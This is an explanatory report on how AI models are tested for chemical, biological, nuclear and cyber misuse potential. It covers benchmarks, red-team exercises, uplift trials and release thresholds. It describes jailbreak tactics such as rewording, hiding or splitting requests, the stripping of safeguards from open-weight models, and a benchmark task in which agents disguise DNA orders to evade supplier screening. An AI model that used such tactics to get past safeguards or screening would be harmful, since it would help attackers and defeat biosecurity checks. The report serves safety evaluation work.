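# Benchmarks and red-team exercises as tools for reducing dual-use hazards from AI models: what the evidence shows

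## What these tests are and what they are meant to prevent

In dangerous-capability testing, model developers and some governments check, usually before release, whether an AI model could help someone carry out a serious attack. The tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, as well as cyberattacks. Testers mostly use capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and red-team exercises, in which people probe the model as an adversary would, sometimes with the help of software. More rarely, researchers run uplift trials, in which they compare people who have the model with people who do not.

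### Dual use

A dual-use hazard is the danger that an ability useful for legitimate work also helps someone cause serious harm. Most dangerous abilities have many legitimate uses, which makes testing more complicated.

Attempts to grow a virus in the laboratory often fail, and the cause may be as simple as a wrong temperature or a spoiled reagent. A model that can identify the likely cause from a description of the failed experiment will save time for a vaccine researcher, but also for someone who wants the virus as a weapon and has no experienced colleague to ask. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, classifies laboratory assistance as "high-impact dual-use" because it reduces human error in ordinary research and also lowers the expertise that a dangerous experiment requires. NIST classifies help with dispersing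 a chemical or biological agent, or with evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers, as "predominantly harmful", and a developer loses little by blocking such help outright.

The standard dual-use example in cyber security is finding flaws in software. Attackers and defenders search for them in much the same way, whether to break in or to make repairs. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), lists automated discovery of vulnerabilities among the abilities that make a model a security risk. It also tells the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to try out AI models for finding and fixing flaws in government software.

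### What a model can do, what it will do, and what it adds

A developer who calls a model safe may be making any of three claims, each about a different quantity: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that it will refuse to use the ability, or that a criminal would gain little from it.

Capability is what the model can do when nothing holds it back. Behaviour under safeguards is what a user actually gets from the released version, once the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, put filters around it or restricted who may use it. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with other available means, usually the internet. As a formula:

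uplift = success rate with the model and other means − success rate with other means alone

A model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it, or it may share everything and add nothing because a textbook would have done as well. NIST gives a worked example of how to estimate the harm a model adds in cyber crime. Suppose a model automates a task that now takes up 20% of the time an attack requires. Each attack then takes 0.8 of the old time, so the same attackers can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The model therefore adds harm equal to 25% of the existing total, whatever that total is. The real effect could be smaller, since the additional targets may be harder to break into, or larger, since quicker attacks may attract more attackers.

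One laboratory task shows how the three methods test different things. An untrained person follows a protocol for growing a harmless virus, the experiment fails, and the person has to find out why.

For a benchmark, specialists write several hundred descriptions of failed experiments whose causes they know, ask the model what caused each failure, and count the correct answers. The test involves no novices and no laboratory work. The score measures the model's capability, provided that the testers use a version that does not refuse the questions.

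A red team starts from the version that customers will use, which should refuse to give the same help when the virus is dangerous. The team rewords the request, hides it in an innocent one or breaks it into harmless-looking pieces, and records how often and how quickly the model complies. This measures the model's behaviour under safeguards. People also use "red-teaming" to describe a test of capability, in which a virologist questions a model without safeguards at length and judges whether its advice would work (NIST calls this expert model assessment). So saying that a model "passed red-teaming" means little unless you know which version the team tested and what it was trying to do.

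In an uplift trial, researchers recruit novices and give half of them the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Both groups then work with a harmless virus in a real laboratory, and the researchers take physical measurements of the cultures to determine who succeeded.

These tests can give results that seem to conflict but are all correct. In an invented example, a model might diagnose 80% of the failures on the benchmark, the red team might succeed in 3 of 50 attempts, and the novices' success rate might rise from 20% to 22% with the model's help. The novices' gain may be small because they don't know what to ask, because they struggle with the manual work, or because the internet group found the same advice elsewhere. Conversely, a model with a middling score might help a lot if it keeps a discouraged beginner trying. NIST suggests that trials record participants'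 confidence and motivation for about this reason.

The quantity that deserves the most weight depends on how the developer releases the model. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, said in an interview that her team had tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The team found that their capabilities were close to those of the leading closed models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". For such models, capability and uplift therefore matter much more than whether the safeguards withstood a red team's attacks.

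### From a test to a smaller hazard

A test reduces the hazard only if it detects the capability, someone acts on the result, and the action works. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all three would hold about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The real probabilities are unknown, but the need for all three conditions is a reason not to put all effort into better tests.

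Detection fails when a test gives a false negative, clearing a model that has the dangerous ability. The options for action in the NIST draft include adding safeguards, narrowing or delaying the release, and holding up development of the model altogether. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that an organisation is only putting on a performance if it does not track its red team's findings, fix the problems and check the fixes. They don't support this with data, though it is hard to see how it could be wrong. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, report that some critics call red-teaming "security theater".

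The last condition, that the action works, is easy to overlook. Refusal training on an open-weight model is weak, on Guerra's evidence, and a developer cannot recall the model once people have downloaded copies. Withholding a model achieves little if attackers already have another tool that serves them as well. Any safeguard on a model also addresses only part of what an attack requires. According to Guerra, the attacker must still obtain materials; design, build and test the agent; turn it into a weapon; and release it. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a state with a weapons programme, so her team also wants screening of DNA orders, early detection of misuse and the means to trace an attack to its source.

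The length of that route also limits what any test can establish. Guerra calls the existing tests "snapshots" because testing the whole route from idea to attack is so difficult. A model that helps with one step does not by itself make an attack likely.

Acting to reduce a hazard can also have drawbacks. If a developer removes virology from the training data, the model may become less useful to vaccine researchers, and it may still infer some of the missing material from the rest of biology.

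### Open benchmarks and closed expert tests

Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark with public questions on it and compare the score with earlier ones. Once the questions exist, the running costs are small. But the most informative questions are too dangerous to publish. A list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen, with correct answers, would itself be a hazard, and NIST advises care before sharing details of specific pathogens or of the steps in an attack. Open benchmarks therefore keep to general knowledge and ordinary laboratory skills. In biology, such questions no longer separate models very well because, according to NIST, leading models often match human experts on tasks that are simpler than the misuse itself. Published questions can also end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization.

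In private testing, an expert can ask the dangerous question directly, follow up on a vague answer and judge whether the instructions would work in a laboratory. Government testers can also draw on secret information about who is likely to attack and how. But such experts are scarce and expensive, and two of them may disagree about the same answer, so NIST recommends a common scoring guide and some disclosure of the experts' backgrounds. A worse problem is that when a company announces that its experts found nothing alarming, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the test was weak. Gillespie and colleagues observe that outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams, that companies have little incentive to disclose their practices, and that most of what the public knows comes from promotional material.

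It makes sense to use both kinds of test, starting with the cheap ones. NIST recommends using inexpensive tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and following up with costlier ones if the result is unclear or worrying. A model that cannot do one easy step will very probably fail at the whole task. Success at that step does not show that the model can do the rest, so some worrying results from cheap benchmarks will not hold up under realistic conditions. An expensive test can also help researchers interpret a cheap one. If researchers have already put one model through a laboratory trial, and a second model scores well below it on troubleshooting questions, the developer can rely on that trial instead of running another. This works only when the second model scores lower, and a developer's new flagship usually scores higher than the old one.

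### From war games to an executive order

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues trace the name to simulations that RAND ran for the US government during the Cold War, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In both cases, some of one's own people play the enemy and look for weak points in the plan. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, applied this method to classified computer systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their defences.

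AI developers adopted red-teaming quickly but loosely. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, though most came from cyber security or the moderation of online platforms. Anthropic had earlier told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot behave badly. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, tried to draw harmful content out of the largest language models. Gillespie and colleagues describe much of this work as a search for hateful, false or biased output. Testing for chemical hazards goes by the same name but is a very different job, because a crowdworker can recognise an insult, while judging whether a synthesis route would work takes a chemist.

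President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, gave the practice official standing. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and escaping human control through deception. The definition was based on what a model could do, so a model met it even if its developer had added safeguards. The label is still loose because, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA pointed out, not every foundation model displays dual-use capabilities.

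The order also instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to share their red-team results with the federal government. Until the government settled on technical criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. This gave the government information it might act on, but the reporting section, as printed in the Federal Register, set no passing score and did not forbid the release of a model that did badly on the tests.

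The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, as his letter to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) confirms. A later order, number 14409, set up a voluntary review framework for companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The steps of a test programme

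The following order broadly matches the objectives in the NIST draft, though in practice developers go back and repeat steps.

1. The developer writes down who might misuse the model, for what attack, and which steps of that attack the model could make easier.
2. It sets a threshold in advance, a level of capability at which it will require stronger safeguards or hold the model back.
3. It protects the model against theft, since a thief could strip out the safeguards.
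4. Testers run inexpensive benchmarks and work at elicitation, the effort to make a model show the best performance it is capable of.
5. Where the benchmarks leave room for doubt, experts question the model at length, and cyber specialists try it in a cyber range, a simulated computer network.
6. If the answer still depends on what people could do with the model's help, researchers run an uplift trial.
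7. A red team attacks the safeguards on the version that the developer intends to release.
8. The developer compares the results with its threshold and decides whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or abandon it.
9. After release the developer watches for misuse, discloses what it safely can about the tests, and tests again when the model or the tools around it change.

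## Deciding which dangers to test for and where to draw the line

A developer cannot test for every misuse of a general-purpose model, and a model that adds nothing for a trained chemist may help a beginner a great deal. Testing therefore starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, with what skills and resources, by what means, and at which steps the attacker would fail without help. Testers use the threat model to decide what to measure, and the developer sets a threshold, the result that should lead it to change its plans.

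### Building a threat model

In its draft guideline, NIST calls such an account a "threat profile" and describes how to write one. NIST revised the voluntary guideline after more than 70 experts commented on the first version.

The developer first forecasts what the planned model will be able to do, using evidence from models of similar ability that people already use. If a weaker model has proved useful for some kind of misuse, the new one needs a test for it. Before training begins, the developer lists its threat profiles. Each profile names the actor, the tasks the actor must complete, the tasks the model could make easier, and the resulting harm. One ability may need several profiles because different actors would use it in different ways, as a criminal gang and a state would with the automated discovery of software flaws. The developer then estimates how likely and severe each harm is,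 taking into account the tools the actor already has. It should also record why it thinks the list is complete enough.

For chemical and biological attacks, NIST separates states from three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It then asks about the actor's laboratory experience, time, access to materials, and skill in using AI models, including getting around safeguards. The attack might involve a known contagious agent, a known non-contagious agent released over a crowd, or a new or enhanced agent.

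The next step is to identify what currently stops this actor. Some barriers are technical, such as the need for unwritten practical know-how. Others are operational, such as the need for equipment and money, or suppliers who check their customers. NIST adds motivational barriers, including the belief that the project is too difficult. A model might weaken that belief by making a complicated process look manageable.

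Without the government's secret information about attackers, a company's threat model is partly guesswork. NIST suggests consulting past incidents and using structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's, and revise their own. It says detailed profiles are mainly needed for models that may extend what malicious actors can do. For other models, a comparison with an existing model is usually enough.

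### Finding the step where help matters

An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. Its chance of success is therefore the product of the chances of the individual steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have worked:

P(attack) = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 50% chance of obtaining the materials, a 4% chance of then producing the agent, and a 50% chance of then delivering it. The whole attack has a 1% chance of succeeding. A model that raises the chance of production to 20% raises the total to 5%, while a model that makes delivery certain raises it only to 2%. For this beginner, testers should focus most on production. A group with an experienced microbiologist might already have a 60% chance at that step, and then even perfect advice on production would multiply the total by less than 1.7.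 If the materials are almost impossible to obtain, the total stays close to zero however good the advice on production is.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study at Amazon built around such chains. For chemical and biological attacks, participants planned how to acquire resources, produce the agent, turn it into a weapon, deploy it, protect themselves and evade defences. The nuclear chain ran from acquiring the material to smuggling it across a border and left out building a weapon. Experts then graded each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, which is the assumption in the formula.

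Gupta and colleagues studied non-experts, a term they define unusually precisely. In biology, a participant must have passed at least one college course in microbiology or a related subject, but must not have completed a major or minor in the life sciences. They argue that people with less training could not act on a model's advice, and that people with more could already plan an attack, so including them would confuse their existing skill with the model's help.

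The argument about the ceiling is weaker than the one about the floor. An expert in one field may be a beginner in another that the attack requires, and NIST lists gaps between disciplines among the technical barriers. An expert might also use a model to attempt something no one has done before. Leaving experts out gives a cleaner test of how much a model helps novices, but a developer can learn little from a reassuring result about the individual with a doctorate on NIST's list.

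### What a threshold can refer to

A threshold can be set for a model's capabilities or for its risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm. In comments on the first NIST draft, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, argued that developers should not decide whether to release a model by comparing risk estimates with a risk threshold. They wanted the guideline to cover capability thresholds as well.

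The historical record suggests why it is so hard to base thresholds directly on risk. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, none of which caused 100 or more casualties. There is therefore almost no data for estimating how much a model changes the frequency of attacks that large. Testers can at least observe a capability, but a capability threshold still depends on an estimate of risk, because someone had to judge how much ability was too much.

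### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 divide chemical and biological hazards in a similar way. The lower level broadly covers helping people with basic training make a known weapon, and the higher one covers new and worse weapons. OpenAI's scale once had more levels. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the lowest was faster access to openly available information, and the highest was a model that could plan and carry out an attack with no human involved.

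The lower thresholds are easier to test. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as Gupta and colleagues quote it, refers to "novice actors" and to five stages from the first idea to release. The most direct evidence that a model had crossed the High threshold would be a trial in which novices with the model completed the difficult stages far more often than novices without it. Anthropic's wording, in the passages they quote, describes an actor with an undergraduate-level education and requires that the model help "significantly" to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. The same trial would be relevant, but the passages give no number for "significantly". If the success rate rose from 5% to 10%, readers could disagree about whether the model had helped significantly, since the rate had doubled but 90% of participants still failed.

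No one can safely test directly whether a model has reached Critical or CB-2, because that would mean creating a new weapon to see whether the model had helped. Testers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experts' opinions of the model's designs or its performance on harmless research problems of similar difficulty. Anyone who declares that a model remains below these levels is therefore making a judgement about how well such evidence predicts the model's ability to help create a new weapon.

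Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are the levels of ability at which the company thinks a model could pose a risk of severe harm without added protective measures. According to Raman and colleagues, early versions had separate levels for amateurs and experts, both only for biological attacks. Gupta and colleagues quote wording that covers all four CBRN classes, describes the actor as "medium resourced", and uses a world without the model as the baseline. To test that kind of attacker, a trial would need participants with the right level of education and a realistic budget, both in the group that uses the model and in the group that doesn't.

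Amazon's threshold is the only one of these that asks whether a model would let people produce and deploy a CBRN weapon "reliably". Gupta and colleagues turned it into a set of measurable conditions, all of which a model must meet before they declare uplift. Three of them concern the model's help and the resulting plans:

- Experts rate at least 10% of the model-assisted plans as reflecting instruction of expert quality.
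- More than 70% of those plans draw on at least one conversation in which the model gave scientific or technical instructions.
- The average estimated chance of success exceeds a figure taken from real plots.

The main condition, "material uplift", requires a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the range on at least one measure of plan quality. The improvement must appear both when people write a plan with the model from the start and when they use it to revise a plan they wrote without it.

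Rules this explicit let outsiders see where they might disagree. A model that greatly helps people start a plan, but does little for a plan they already have, would not meet the main condition. The 10% rule can also miss large relative increases when the probabilities are small. If experts gave unaided plans a 3% chance of causing mass casualties and aided plans a 12% chance, the estimated risk would quadruple, but the increase of nine percentage points would fall below the threshold.

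Another problem is that the bars based on real plots differ widely between hazard classes. In the database, 214 of 387 chemical plots, 23 of 89 biological plots and 3 of 42 radiological plots led to the use of an agent, so the bars for successful delivery are 55%, 26% and 7%. A plan with an estimated 20% chance would clear only the radiological bar. This is partly reasonable, since 20% is nearly three times the historical rate for radiological plots. But that rate is based on three cases, and if one more of the 42 plots had led to use, the bar would have been nearly 10%. Only the radiological plans met the study's main condition, and any comparison between hazard classes should take the different bars into account.

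### The Berkeley recommendations

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation. In February 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations to help companies and governments choose that point. For CBRN weapons, they set the threshold at the point where a model is "substantially more useful" than baseline sources, such as the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals, for finding information and for planning and carrying out an attack. They recommend human uplift studies, with expert ratings or tests of statistical significance, to find out whether a model has reached that threshold.

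Their distinction between minimal and substantial increases addresses an incentive problem. If any detectable increase counted as intolerable, developers would have reason to run insensitive tests. They want tests that can detect small increases, which should lead to closer testing and more work on safeguards but not automatically stop a release. They don't put a number on "substantial", but their example of an increase that is detectable and not substantial is 10% on a single dimension, such as accuracy or completeness. Gupta and colleagues measure improvement against the range of the scale and also require statistical significance, but they count an improvement of about that size as material, so two careful teams could draw opposite conclusions from similar data.

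For cyber operations, Raman and colleagues would draw the line at help with novel or highly sophisticated attacks, at changes in attackers' methods that outpace defenders, or at attacks on previously unaffected kinds of target. Testers can look for only the first of these in the model alone, because the other two depend on how quickly defenders respond. Raman and colleagues also allow for a firm line to come earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyber attacks, because software patches are usually quicker and cheaper than new physical defences.

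Raman and colleagues set their thresholds low on purpose. They accept that a novice's knowledge of CBRN weapons might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, but they think estimates of that chance are too unreliable to depend on. As a result, some models will cross a threshold without adding much danger. That seems acceptable if crossing leads to more safeguards or closer testing, but it is harder to defend if it means the model can't be released at all.

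### Where public tests exist

The table shows what kind of public test covers each step. "Written plans" means that participants described how they would carry out the step and experts judged the description, as in the Amazon study. Governments may have secret tests that fill some of the gaps.

| Hazard | Knowledge and planning | Acquiring materials | Production | Scale-up | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
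| Biological | Question sets and several human studies | Thin: written plans | Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes; DNA assembly tasks | Thin: written plans | Thin: written plans |
| Chemical | Question sets; written plans | Thin: written plans | Thin: written plans | Thin: written plans | Thin: written plans |
| Radiological | Thin: written plans | Thin: written plans | Thin: written plans | Thin: written plans | Thin: written plans |
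| Nuclear | Thin: written plans | Thin: written plans for theft and smuggling | No human study | No human study | No human study |
| Cyber | Question sets | Few physical materials to acquire | Tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | Multi-step attacks in cyber ranges | Thin for live, defended networks |

Testing has concentrated on biology. Of the eleven human studies that Gupta and colleagues list, including their own, nine deal only or mainly with biology. Chemistry has some question sets, including DualChem, but no comparable series of human studies. By contrast, about three quarters of the real chemical, biological and radiological plots in the database were chemical, and eleven of those caused 100 or more casualties. The best defence of the emphasis on biology is severity, since an agent that spreads from person to person could start a pandemic and a chemical cannot. This justifies testing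 biology first, but a model that passes the biological tests can't be assumed to be safe in chemistry, and the Amazon results differed from one hazard class to another.

Even in biology, coverage is poor outside planning and laboratory work. A realistic test of acquisition might have participants approach real suppliers, which would create the danger the test is supposed to prevent. NIST suggests a safer test in which the model deals with an isolated copy of a commercial service, such as a DNA supplier. Scale-up is similarly hard to test, because making a larger quantity is part of what makes an agent dangerous. The Amazon study included scale-up in the production step, so its production grades don't show whether a model helped with scale-up itself.

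There is also little evidence about skilled actors. Half of the 100 participants in OpenAI's 2024 biological study were experts, but most of the other studies listed focused on novices. None simulated a state programme, with its teams of scientists and specialised facilities. State programmes may need a model's help least, though the higher thresholds are largely about skilled people.

### Biological AI tools

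Most of these tests examine language models. Biological AI tools, which are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules, need different tests. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity specialists at first distinguished between language models, which "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices, and biological tools, which "raise the ceiling" by extending what experts can do.

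Schuett and colleagues asked NIST to say that its guideline could also apply to biological design tools. The second draft still excludes specialised models, though it acknowledges that people can misuse them and that measuring their abilities requires other methods. Raman and colleagues cite a 2022 case that shows why the omission matters. Researchers made simple changes to a drug-discovery model, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic, some more so than known chemical warfare agents. NIST notes that new designs are difficult to assess because testers often have no existing baseline and no safe way to test them in a laboratory.

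Some tests examine the language model that might operate a biological tool. Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND took this approach in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench, which tests AI agents on some of the practical tasks involved in assembling viral DNA. On well-documented procedures, the leading models matched or outperformed biologists who had doctorates and experience in both laboratory work and coding. Their results were more mixed on tasks that required biological creativity.

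A developer who thinks a biological tool is too dangerous to share can publish a paper about it but withhold the code and trained model. Righetti and colleagues warn that coding agents, language models that write and run software, could help people get around such restrictions by building or modifying harmful tools themselves. In October 2026, researchers from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, and the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio published the first test of whether agents can rebuild a tool from its description.

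Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, gave four coding agents the training data and either the abstract of the original paper or its full text. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The team scored each rebuilt tool on one task and compared it with the original:

reproduction fidelity = (score of the rebuilt tool ÷ score of the original) × 100%

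The three targets were ProteinMPNN, which proposes a sequence for a given protein shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures; and an unnamed, closed-source tool that designs molecules. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full paper, for 72 attempts in all.

On ProteinMPNN, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, averaged 109.5% with the paper and 101.0% with only the abstract. The other three agents averaged between 77% and 92% with the paper. A score above 100% means the agent optimised harder for this one measure, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not claim it built a better tool. On the closed-source tool, every agent averaged between 99% and 102%. An attempt cost about $13 for the closed-source tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN, including computing.

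The closed-source result bears most directly on whether secrecy works, but it comes from the easiest test. The tool was the least complex of the three, and the score counted how many of the generated molecules were chemically valid. Almost all the molecules were distinct, and most were absent from the training data, so the agents had not simply found a trivial solution. But validity does not show whether a molecule is useful or what biological effect it has.

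Scores alone would have hidden the agents' failure on RFdiffusion3, the most complex model. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100%, but it had built a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but its structures almost entirely lacked one of the two main building patterns of natural proteins. Muthupandiyan and colleagues count no attempt as a clear success. However, the original developers' training code scored 0% when they ran it for the same 12 hours. The agents' failure may therefore reflect the time limit as much as their ability, and it gives little assurance that an attacker with more computing power would also fail.

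The results are also harder to interpret because the agents may have seen ProteinMPNN in training, since it dates from 2022 and its code is public. An automated judge found clear or possible signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the closed-source tool. Giving the agents the full paper raised average fidelity on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% but made no useful difference elsewhere, which might mean that abstracts are enough or that the agents already knew the rest.

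The study gave the agents suitable training data at the start, so it did not test how they would perform without it. Restricting the data may therefore still be a means of control. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code is not enough to control a tool's capabilities, and they call for more research on restricting access to data. For developers of coding agents, the result adds a step to the threat chain, because an attacker who lacks the right biological tool may now ask a model to build one. A test made up only of biology questions would miss that.

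## Writing, scoring and trusting capability benchmarks

Once a developer has a threat model, specialists must turn it into tasks that a computer can set and mark. Four benchmarks illustrate the main choices. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 2024, tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. ABC-Bench tests AI agents on DNA design and laboratory automation tasks, and DualChem, released in October 2026, covers laboratory chemistry.

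### Writing and checking the questions

For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) started from threat models for biological, chemical and cyber attacks and worked out what an attacker would need to know at each stage. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The 4,157 questions in the first version cost more than $200,000, or about $48 each. The conference version has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, breaks these down into 1,987 questions on cyber security, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

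Because the questions would be public, Li and colleagues left out the most dangerous ones and asked instead about knowledge that comes before the dangerous step, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. For example, a question might cover just one of a cyberweapon's several components. They also removed sensitive material and anything restricted by US export rules. The benchmark therefore measures a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and its name includes the word "proxy".

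SecureBio's VCT has 322 questions, many with images, on growing viruses, altering them genetically and troubleshooting failed experiments. It leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) explain that VCT's writers wanted questions people could not answer by searching the internet. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real danger than WMDP, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz.

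The 600 DualChem questions range from molecular design to synthesis and purification. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote them for Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests. Evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed the questions. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes them as realistic and deliberately ambiguous, so that an honest student and a poisoner might ask the same thing. Scale worked with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, called CAISI until autumn 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

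*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent programming tools and requires a finished product instead of answers to questions. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and that join into a given sequence. In Screening Evasion, it must also disguise the pieces so that suppliers' checks for dangerous orders miss them. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code for an inexpensive laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. Together, the tasks cover part of one route to a hazardous DNA sequence.

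### Scoring rules and human baselines

The scoring rule can change a result a great deal. WMDP questions have four options, so the bottom of its scale is about 25%, the score from random guessing. SecureBio recommends a stricter rule for VCT, under which the model must pick every correct statement in a list and no incorrect one. With five statements, at least one of them correct, a guesser has 1 chance in 31. Ho and Berg note that this format is harder for models than writing a free answer. A developer can therefore raise the score by switching to free answers, without changing the model.

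Free-text answers also need a grader. RAND has tried using software to grade them, but Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that the software's accuracy needs more rigorous study. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in ABC-Bench by having a program check the agent's finished product, for instance whether the robot code runs and moves the right volumes. They give partial credit for each criterion the agent meets.

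Human experts take the same test so that readers can interpret the models' scores. On VCT, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o matched the median virologist. By June 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, had reached 43.8%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test.

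DualChem's human baseline comes from people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50%, with the best at about 67%. Sehwag's announcement gives no score for specialists, so it is unclear whether 67% is an expert's score or only a good student's. The assisted graduates did about as well as the average model alone, which might mean they mostly passed on the answers of the model helping them.

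The ABC-Bench results look the most dramatic. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task, and the model scores in the table exclude refused attempts.

| Task | Experts' mean score | Lowest and highest model scores | Models that refused at least half their attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 (12 experts) | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 of 8 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 (13 experts) | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |
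| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 (9 experts) | 0.51 to 1.00 | None |

The expert baseline is less reliable than these averages suggest. The published percentiles for Fragment Design show that a model scoring 0.75 beat seven of the twelve experts, and a model scoring 0.76 beat eleven. Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75. The twelfth matched the best model's perfect score. These five scores account for the experts' entire average, so the other seven experts must have scored zero or very close to it. Every model outperformed the median expert, as Liu and colleagues report, but the median expert's score was itself close to zero.

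They suggest that so many experts failed because the task required a Python script, whereas a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. Several submissions contained coding errors. The experts had at least two years of Python experience and up to five hours per task, but received no feedback between tasks. The models' scores still show that agents can do these tasks, but they are weaker evidence that agents do them better than a competent biologist working in the usual way.

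### When two scores really differ

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its writers might have asked, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different score. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 58% on 322 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 322), or about 5.4 percentage points. Its score on a very large set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 63%. The best model on DualChem scored 67% on 600 questions, which still leaves a margin of 3.8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

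Suppose two models score 55% and 61% on the 322 questions. If the two results were independent, the margin of error on that gap of about 6 points would be 7.6 points. Nobody could rank the models with confidence from the totals alone.

The results are not independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. A tester can therefore look only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The second model has 19 more correct answers than the first. If the models disagreed on 43 questions, the second must have answered 31 of them correctly and the first 12. The margin of error on the gap then shrinks to about 4 points, and the second model is very probably better. If they disagreed on 121 questions, split 70 to 51, the margin is 6.7 points and the ranking remains uncertain. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues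 for publishing results for each question, which would let outsiders do this calculation.

A published margin of error may measure only how much a score varies between runs. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on VCT over at least ten runs, and a margin that small can't reflect anything else. It is the right margin for the model's performance on these 322 questions. For virology troubleshooting in general, the uncertainty could be as high as 5.5 points. The experts' scores are even less certain, because experts often answered only some of the questions. An expert who scored 22% on 20 questions would have a margin of roughly 18 points.

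### Wrong answer keys

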